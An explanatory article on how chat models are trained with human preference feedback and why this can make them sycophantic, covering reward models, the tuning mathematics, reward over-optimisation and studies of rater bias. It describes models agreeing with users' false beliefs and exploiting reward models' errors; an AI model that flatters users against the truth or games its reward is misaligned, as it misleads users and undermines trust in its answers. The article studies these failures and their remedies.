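# Why chat models give answers people prefer rather than the best answer, and whether phrases such as "take a deep breath" or an offered tip help

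## How chat models learn to answer, and what "the best answer" means

A chat model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies to written requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers shape its replies partly by asking people which of several answers they like better, so the model may learn to give answers people like instead of correct ones. Many users also believe they can get better work out of the same model by telling it to take a deep breath, promising it a tip or threatening it. Whether either claim is true depends on how a model learns to answer and what counts as a better answer.

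### From text prediction to a chat model

A chat model first learns to predict text. The developer splits text from the web, books and code into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Training usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject. Predicting text well requires considerable ability. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of continuing a worked solution to "347 × 28", which requires some command of multiplication.

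This stage produces a base model, which continues text without any special tendency to answer questions. Lambert compares a base model with a chat model using the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completes it with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model based on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

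Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into a chat model. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to predict example answers that contractors had written to user requests, using about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text that a model receives). GPT-3 was still learning to predict text, but the text now came from people doing an assistant's job. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining one character, the Assistant persona, out of the many that a base model can voice.

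Imitation needs people who can write excellent answers. Judging answers is easier than writing them, so the next stage collected comparisons. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. In a sample pair from Lambert's lecture, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The winning answer mentions Rayleigh scattering, and the losing one says "it's basically just physics". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the record of such a pair can hide how strongly the rater preferred the winner. The record also gives no reason for the choice, so a win for accuracy looks the same in the data as a win for a warmer tone.

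People cannot rate every answer the model writes during training, so Ouyang and colleagues trained another network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. The difference between two answers' rewards is the predicted log odds that a rater would prefer the first to the second, so a single reward means nothing on its own. If the rewards are equal, the predicted split is even. A difference of 1 means that 73% of raters are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 means 88%. An answer's truth affects its reward only so far as raters notice and favor it.

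Ouyang and colleagues report that any two raters gave the same verdict only 72.6% of the time. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for other raters.

In the last stage, the model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty that grew as the model's output probabilities moved away from those it had after imitation limited how far the model could exploit the reward model's errors. This tuning towards a learned reward is called preference training, or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Two alternatives need less computation. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model on the winning and losing answers without a separate reward model. Rejection sampling draws several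 answers, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it.

The recipe worked very well by its own measure, as raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks where an answer should use only the information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Preference and correctness can therefore rise together, and any account of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement) has to allow for that. But Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could miss a false premise in a request and hedge at length over a simple question. They had put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluation they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which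 they described as what they really cared about.

### What developers have added since

Few leading models still follow the simple 2022 recipe. One change is that much of the feedback still called "human" now comes from language models. An early version was Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022. Lambert explains in *Lecture 13* that the model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, and also uses the list to produce preference data. AI feedback is cheap to collect in bulk, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that it may pass on the judge model's biases.

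A written rubric makes judging more definite by breaking the quality of an answer to a particular prompt into explicit criteria. A judge model checks each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the judge's quality. *PaperGym* (2026) warns that the model in training can exploit whatever the judge overlooks.

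Where an answer can be checked automatically, checkable rewards remove the judge's taste from training. A program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers chose this method over RLHF because every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had an automatic check. This let them do without a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the training signal. The method suits mathematics and programming but is much less useful for requests such as advice on a difficult letter.

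Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces how developers have combined these methods. Tülu 3, from 2024, was trained on about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, then on a smaller set of some 10,000 prompts with rewards for answers that could be checked. DeepSeek R1, a model built for reasoning, was instead trained at length on checkable problems first, with preference reward models added near the end alongside more checkable problems. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and merging their skills into a single final model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses automatic checks for some tasks, a model that compares answers with a fixed reference for others, and a rubric-based judge for research reports.

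The amount of preference training varies from model to model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that it shapes "taste well and correctness poorly", and that developers often skip it when they train models for reasoning or for work as agents. Developers still use it for general chat models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several considerations behind ChatGPT's reward signals, including, as separate items, whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

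"RLHF-tuned" therefore describes only part of a current model's training. A 2022 result from a model trained with one learned reward may not apply to a model trained with many reward signals. If a model gives a flattering answer in 2026, the fact that its training included some RLHF is not enough to show that RLHF was the cause.

### Two gaps

Suppose a user asks a chat model who first reached the South Pole and adds, "I'm pretty sure it was Robert Scott." A correcting reply would be, "It was Roald Amundsen, on 14 December 1911. Scott's party arrived about five weeks later." A pleasing reply might give the wrong answer with accurate details: "Yes, you're right! Captain Scott reached the Pole in January 1912 after a gruelling march across the ice."

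A rater who shares the user's belief, or who has forty more comparisons to finish and doesn't check the facts, may well choose the pleasing reply. The difference between the answer a judge prefers and the correct answer can be called the approval gap. The judge may be the user, a paid rater, a reward model or another language model, and the gap may differ for each. This definition assumes that a correct answer exists. For a poem or a letter of condolence, there is often only judged quality, which is a score from a person or a model, so "better" means better in that judge's opinion.

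Encouraging phrases concern a different gap, the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the answer a model gives and the best answer the same model could give under another wording or on another draw. Draws differ because chat software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can produce Amundsen on one occasion and Scott on the next. If a model names Amundsen in three draws out of ten, a batch of ten draws will contain at least one correct answer about 97% of the time, but somebody still has to recognise it. A user who keeps the answer with the highest reward (best-of-N) relies on the reward model to identify the correct one, which reintroduces the approval gap.

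The other wording must not give away the answer. A hint such as "Wasn't it Amundsen?" would greatly improve the reply without showing what the model could do unaided. A motivational cue, such as an offered tip or a plea to try hard, is a fair test because it changes the emotion, stakes or incentive of a request without adding information about the task.

An early measurement of the effect of wording comes from InstructGPT, whose answers raters preferred to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues put a prefix with examples of the desired behaviour in front of each request to GPT-3. A better prompt therefore gave the untuned model part of the apparent advantage of training. Two of the researchers had competed to find that prefix, with an hour each to experiment, and the winning entry was the one whose answers earned the highest reward. The prefix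 was thus chosen for approval, which leaves open whether it also made GPT-3 correct more often. The same uncertainty applies to any claim that a phrase "improves" answers when the only evidence is that a judge liked them more.

Either gap can exist without the other. Suppose a small model's training text barely mentioned Amundsen. The model confirms the user's guess about Scott because it hasn't learned the right answer, and the rater approves. The approval gap is wide, but there is no elicitation gap, because no tip, threat or second attempt will produce a better answer. A slip in a long multiplication shows an elicitation gap without an approval gap, since no rater wants the wrong product but another attempt may well give the right one. Both gaps are present when a model answers Amundsen to the bare question but Scott once the user adds the guess. Asking the bare question several times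 is therefore a simple way to tell whether the model doesn't know the answer or is agreeing with the user, and researchers who skip this step can't tell which they have measured.

### Benchmarks and chance

Researchers measure correctness with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers or automatic tests. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. A score means little unless it is compared with what guessing would earn. In the *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), each question has ten options, so random guessing would score 10%. The best of the 42 models in its ranking scored 53.17%, while models that scored between 14% and 25% did only modestly better than guessing. The paper also cautions against ranking the models in the middle of its table precisely, because their scores differ so little.

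The same caution applies to differences between wordings. Suppose a model answers the South Pole question with Amundsen in half its draws, whatever the wording. A user who asks once without a tip and then once with one has a one-in-four chance of seeing a wrong answer followed by the right one, and may conclude that the tip helped when it had no effect.

Larger tests reduce this problem more slowly than one might expect. Suppose a researcher puts 200 questions to a model with and without an encouraging phrase, and accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, or six more correct answers. The two runs might have differed on 30 questions, with 18 answered correctly only with the phrase and 12 only without it. Thirty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 36% of the time. A three-point gain on a test of this size could therefore easily occur even if the phrase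 had no effect. Asking each question several times helps to average out the luck of a single run, but it cannot show whether the result would hold for different questions.

The more phrases a researcher tests, the more likely it is that a useless one will seem to work. If a researcher tests 20 useless phrases and counts as a success any result that chance alone would produce one time in 20, on average one phrase will succeed. Reporting that phrase without the other 19 makes a chance result look like a real effect. Retesting the phrase on new questions that weren't used to choose it helps guard against this. It also helps to compare the phrase with a neutral sentence of similar length, because an encouraging phrase makes the prompt longer and changes its words, and either change might affect the answers even if the encouragement does not.

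## What theory predicts when a model is tuned to a learned preference score

In the South Pole example, suppose the model agrees with the user's guess of Robert Scott 30% of the time and names Roald Amundsen the other 70%. Its developer then tunes it with a reward model that gives agreeing answers somewhat higher rewards. If training works as intended, how often the tuned model agrees depends on that 30%, the rewards and the strength of the tuning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general rule and traces it to the choices raters make.

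### From comparisons to a tuned model

Most reward models turn a difference in rewards into a predicted preference with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A reward difference of 1 gives the 73% mentioned earlier. Training a reward model means searching for the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The formula places all answers to a prompt on one scale, so log odds add up. If answer A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2, though real raters may not be that consistent.

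The next stage, preference training, usually measures how far the chat model has moved by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the tuned model might give, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the tuned model's answers. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Training maximises

average reward − (KL divergence / β)

where β sets the strength of the optimisation. A large β makes movement cheap. The "old" probabilities belong to the model that enters this stage, after any training on example answers. It is simplest to call it the starting model.

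This problem has an exact solution:

tuned probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out in an appendix, rewrites the training objective as a constant minus a multiple of the KL divergence between the model and the distribution in the formula. A KL divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so no other model does better. (Notation varies. In that paper β multiplies the penalty, so the exponent is the reward divided by β.)

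Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward model is perfect. With the penalty, tuning only reweights the answers the starting model could already produce, so an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards.

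### When agreement grows

If every agreeing answer in the South Pole example has a reward 1 higher than every correction, and β is 1, the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by e. The odds go from 30:70 to about 82:70, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%.

Rewards in practice vary within each group. The first theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers that case, and it applies to any behaviour that an observer can score, such as agreement, length or the use of bullet points:

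change in the behaviour = covariance of the behaviour with exp(β × reward) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have above-average values of exp(β × reward). Tuning therefore increases agreement with a false belief exactly when this covariance is positive. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, and that the starting model shows with probability p, the covariance splits into two factors:

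change = p × (1 − p) × (average of exp(β × reward) with the behaviour − the same average without it) / Z

With p at 0.3, the example gives 0.21 × 1.718 / 1.516, or 24 percentage points, as before.

Under weak optimisation, β is small and exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward. The change is then approximately β × p × (1 − p) × the reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. If β is 0.1, this approximation gives a rise of 2.1 points, which is correct to the first decimal place. If β is 1, it gives 21 points instead of 24. Under weak optimisation, then, the sign of the reward gap is enough to predict the direction of the change.

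Strong optimisation can reverse the direction, because exponentials magnify rare high rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a small construction. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, an excellent one, earns 3. The average correction then earns 0.3, so the reward gap is 0.7 in favour of agreement. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 34% at a β of 0.5. At a β of 2 it drops to 7%, because exp(2 × 3) is about 403 and exp(2 × 1) is only about 7, so the few excellent corrections receive most of the probability. Similarly, a few flattering answers with extreme rewards can raise agreement even when corrections earn more on average. A developer who knows only the average rewards therefore can't be sure whether strong optimisation will raise or lower agreement.

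A similar rule covers best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In place of exp(β × reward), the theorem uses the answer's rank, measured as the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher, raised to the power N − 1. The size of the reward gap therefore doesn't matter. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, however slightly, the winner is a correction only when all N draws are corrections. With four draws, each with a 70% chance of being a correction, that happens with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so agreement reaches 76%.

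The table shows the rate of agreement after tuning or selection for three starting rates. Every agreeing answer again has a reward exactly 1 higher than every correction.

| Agreement at the start | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 3.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 34% | 81% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% | 76% | 99.7% |

In the top row, the model is already sure and agrees with the user in only 1% of draws. There p × (1 − p) is about 0.01, so the reward gap that added 24 points before now adds fewer than two. Sycophancy from this source should therefore concentrate on questions where the starting model is unsure. Shapira and colleagues write that confidence effectively removes the effect. That is right for mild optimisation, but stronger optimisation can overcome the confidence. At a β of 5, a model that was almost always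 correct agrees with the user in 60% of draws.

"Sure" here means sure when the prompt includes the user's guess. A model may name Amundsen in 99 draws out of 100 when asked the question alone, but agree with the user's wrong guess in 30 out of 100 when the prompt includes it. The formula uses the 30%. Confidence also makes errors harder to correct. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 99% of the time and the reward favours corrections by 1, tuning at a β of 1 reduces agreement only to 97%.

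Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change in practice. They instructed a model to write both agreeing and correcting answers to questions that included a user's wrong guess, then scored the answers with public reward models, which favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then drew answers from a different model and applied best-of-N. As N grew, agreement increased on the prompts where the gap had favoured it and decreased on the others. This showed that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to write also holds for the answers another model gives without such instructions. The experiment could hardly have refuted the best-of-N rule itself, which is a mathematical identity.

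### Where the reward gap comes from

Optimisation can magnify a difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers, but it can't create one. If the reward model is trained on comparisons, the difference has to come from them, particularly from those between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. A choice between two agreeing answers gives no direct information about whether agreement is better than correction.

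The bias is the log odds that a rater prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all possible pairs of such answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average equals the reward gap if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model has learned them perfectly. The gap is 1 if raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every pair, and −1 if they choose it 27% of the time. In the second case, tuning at a β of 1 cuts agreement from 30% to 14%, so preference training can reduce sycophancy as readily as increase it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, also concludes from the theorems that the outcome depends on the bias in the comparison data.

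Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs even when the reward gap favours correction, because the gap averages log odds, which give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are politely worded, and raters prefer each of them to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is so fawning that raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log odds are 0.41 for each polite answer and −4.60 for the fawning one, so their weighted average is −0.09, which favours correction. By the same arithmetic, the gap can favour agreement even when raters prefer correction in most pairs.

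Shapira and colleagues show that such a reversal is possible however large the majority, but it probably matters in practice only when the majority is narrow. In a set-up like this one, with two kinds of agreeing answer, agreement could win 90% of comparisons and still have the lower average reward only if the bad kind won less than once in a billion billion comparisons, a rate too low for any real dataset to reveal.

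This bias favours whatever the user believes, so it need not favour any particular answer. Raters may reward "yes, it was Scott" for one user and "yes, it was Shackleton" for another. Balancing the data to include users on both sides of every dispute would therefore not remove the bias.

Raters might have this bias for at least two reasons. Agreement can feel kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and choose the answer that looks true. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because any misconception in the prompt is then also the judge's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that this kind of labelling produces more sycophantic models than labelling by independent raters. The conjecture applies directly to products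 that learn from users' reactions to their own conversations.

### What the theorems leave out

The link from comparisons to rewards assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. It also assumes that a single score per answer can explain raters' choices. When it can't, the averaged log odds and the reward gap may have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the log odds favour agreement by 0.32, while the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards favour correction by 0.07.

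Suppose that all relevant true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and that the reward model's predictions for pairs of agreeing and correcting answers are off by five percentage points on average. The gap can then fall short of the averaged log odds by at most 0.56. A rater bias of 1 would therefore leave a gap of at least 0.44, but a bias of 0.3 might leave none.

The tuned-policy formula is an idealisation too. A real algorithm trains a network of limited capacity for a limited time, so it may stop well short of the optimum or reach a different compromise. The best-of-N result avoids this problem because it describes the selection procedure directly.

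Current chat models also learn from several rewards at once, whereas the formulas contain only one. The covariance theorem holds for any reward, so that one reward can be a weighted sum of several. If a preference score is 1 point higher for agreement than for correction, and an automatic check of correctness adds 2 points to every correction, the combined reward is 1 point higher for correction and agreement falls. On prompts without such a check, the preference score alone may still determine whether agreement rises or falls.

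### Why more optimisation can make answers worse

The theorems assume that the reward model accurately captures what raters prefer. In practice it is an approximation learned from a finite sample of their preferences, and a model tuned hard enough may find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study that used models of the GPT-3 generation.

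Measuring the effect with people would have required many new judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a program instead. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a chat model against each proxy and tracked both its score and the gold score.

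The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In the best-of-N formula, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly that rate falls. The curve peaks where d equals a / 2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that point, the selected answer is worse on average than a single random draw. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before it did harm.

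Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They chose it by trying several forms, and it must fail very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

They explain the curves with two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In the first, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error, so choosing a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error. If quality and error follow bell-shaped distributions with equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality. This kind of noise can therefore slow the improvement but never turn it into a decline.

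Something else has to go wrong to cause a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the comparisons. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any rater saw, where extra words no longer help. This explanation fits the curves, though the experiment didn't isolate it from other possible causes.

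One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With one of the weaker proxies, best-of-10 selected "A sponge". Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions are noisy, but the pothole result also illustrates that the "gold" score is only a larger reward model's estimate of quality. They acknowledge that the set-up leaves out any mismatch between what raters choose and what people want.

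An answer can go wrong in two ways. The tornado wins because the proxy wrongly predicts what its judge would prefer, and the judge would immediately reject it. The sycophantic answer about Scott wins because the reward model has correctly learned that raters like it. More comparisons from the same raters should reduce the first kind of error, but they would only reinforce the high score for agreeing about Scott. Raters' approval of the final model is also a poor way to detect the second problem, because sycophantic answers raise approval.

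In their runs, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty in the training objective, often described as protection against over-optimisation, worked much like stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Methods that skip the separate reward model can also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and similar methods. In place of a gold score, it used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted that win rate well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

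Until recently, it was unclear how much optimisation a given set of comparisons could support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons. The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a model can't knowingly choose an answer better than the best of those it has information about. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of many random draws improves only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

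Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of selection achieved. The predicted curve fitted closely, while curves proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse. A curve proportional to log M itself fitted almost as well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Under that formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the data-dependent term by only about 40%. A developer would also struggle to stop at the peak, because locating it requires the gold score, which nobody has for human preferences. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law on human judgements or on models that have been through policy training.

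### A penalty on agreement

Since the sycophantic kind of error sits in the raters' preferences, one remedy is to correct the reward before optimising it. Shapira and colleagues look for the model that stays closest to the ordinary tuned model, in KL divergence, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that exactly one model meets this description, and that a developer would obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of each agreeing answer to the prompt:

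penalty = (1/β) × log(average of exp(β × reward) for agreeing answers / the same average for corrections)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In the South Pole example the penalty is 1, which cancels the reward gap, so agreement stays at 30%. The method preserves everything else the reward model has learned about good answers. It also leaves the original 30% in place, because its goal is only to prevent sycophancy from increasing. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which holds agreement steady on average.

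The correction applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so the developer has to know which those are. A penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict a user who correctly suggests Amundsen. The developer can tell whether the user is wrong when a training question has a known answer, but many of the conversations in which flattery does harm involve questions without one.

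The developer also needs a detector that recognises agreement, which might be another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the chat model's internal activations. Open agreement is easier to detect than a reply that never confirms the guess but praises Scott's achievement at the Pole at length. Suppose half of the agreeing answers are veiled in this way and the detector misses them all. With the penalty of 1, total agreement still rises from 30% to 44%, and veiled answers more than double, from 15% to 32%. Like the preference score, the detector is learned, and Shapira and colleagues expect training to exploit its systematic errors.

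They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Their own version remains theoretical, and they leave future experiments to test whether it would harm other qualities less than a cruder penalty would.

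## What raters and reward models favour

In theory, preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether people prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user or answers that correct the user. Some researchers study these preferences by labelling the answers in existing preference datasets and checking what the preferred ones have in common. Others write pairs of answers that differ in one respect and test which answer people or reward models favour.

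Raters are sometimes right to prefer the more pleasing answer. For example, a rater may prefer "Scott did reach the Pole, but Amundsen's party got there five weeks earlier" to "No, you're wrong, it was Amundsen". Both replies are correct, but the gentler one also tells the user more. Errors come from raters who can't or don't check an answer.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. The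 regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4, also helped an answer win.

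A six-point advantage is small in one comparison, a split of 56 to 44, but optimisation can magnify it. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would give agreeing answers a reward 0.24 higher. By the tuning formula, a model that starts by agreeing with a false belief 30% of the time would then agree 35% of the time at a β of 1, and 59% at a β of 5.

The regression doesn't account for whether the user was right. If a user correctly suggests Amundsen, the model should agree, and a rater who rewards that answer isn't rewarding sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem at Meta by using a language model as a grader. It labelled each claim by a user as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then rated the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test examples,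 its judgement of whether the answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

They applied the grader to 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF and two other datasets. One contains votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. The other, Community Alignment, contains choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

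The gaps, in percentage points, varied with the kind of claim the user had made:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

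Much of the preference for agreement therefore occurs where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found more social sycophancy in preferred than in rejected answers in four datasets, but only by small margins. However, the new study doesn't rule out that a model could learn to agree in general from a dataset full of valid claims, where agreement is rewarded for good reasons.

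The large Chatbot Arena gap on invalid moral claims is harder to justify. Voters there write the prompts they judge, so they may be defending their own views, as Shapira and colleagues conjectured. HH-RLHF workers judged answers as if they had written the requests, and their gap on the same kind of claim was only 3.4 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions. The effect of stakes differed too. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the overall gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A single figure for how much people prefer agreement would hide most of this variation.

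### When raters cannot check

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters who had no access to the internet or other fact-checking tools. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a podcast and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common false beliefs, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers, choosing between one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively.

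The workers tended to prefer the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no stake in hearing them confirmed. The false answers were also unusually persuasive, because a reward model had selected each one from 4,096 drafts. The experiment therefore tests how well non-experts resist a highly capable but misleading writer, which they may rarely have to do when labelling ordinary preference data.

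The researchers tested the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on the same choice. It scored the agreeing answer above a correction without details 95% of the time. That figure overstates how strongly the model favours false answers, because the agreeing answer was polished and detailed. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, though on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

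To see how much such mistakes matter, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to give sycophantic answers, generated 4,096 responses to each misconception, and tried to select a truthful one. When a perfect judge of truth made the selection, about 25% of the chosen answers to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic, presumably because there was no better answer to choose. About 75% were sycophantic when the Claude 2 reward model was used instead. Across all the misconceptions, selection by this reward model reduced sycophancy, but much less than a perfect judge would have.

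### When raters could check but don't

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several models, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also marked a sample themselves. The workers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, and the researchers in 20.3%.

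Some of the models had hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Workers found factual errors in the authoritative answers 2.2% of the time, while the researchers found them 24.6% of the time. For the cautious answers, the rates were 7.1% and 12.5%. The workers thus ranked the three styles for accuracy in the reverse of the researchers' order, rating the authoritative answers most accurate although the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers' marks are not strictly unbiased, and they cover only about 60 answers per style if the sample was evenly spread. A difference of a few answers could therefore change their ranking of the styles, but it couldn't close the gap between their error rates and the workers'.

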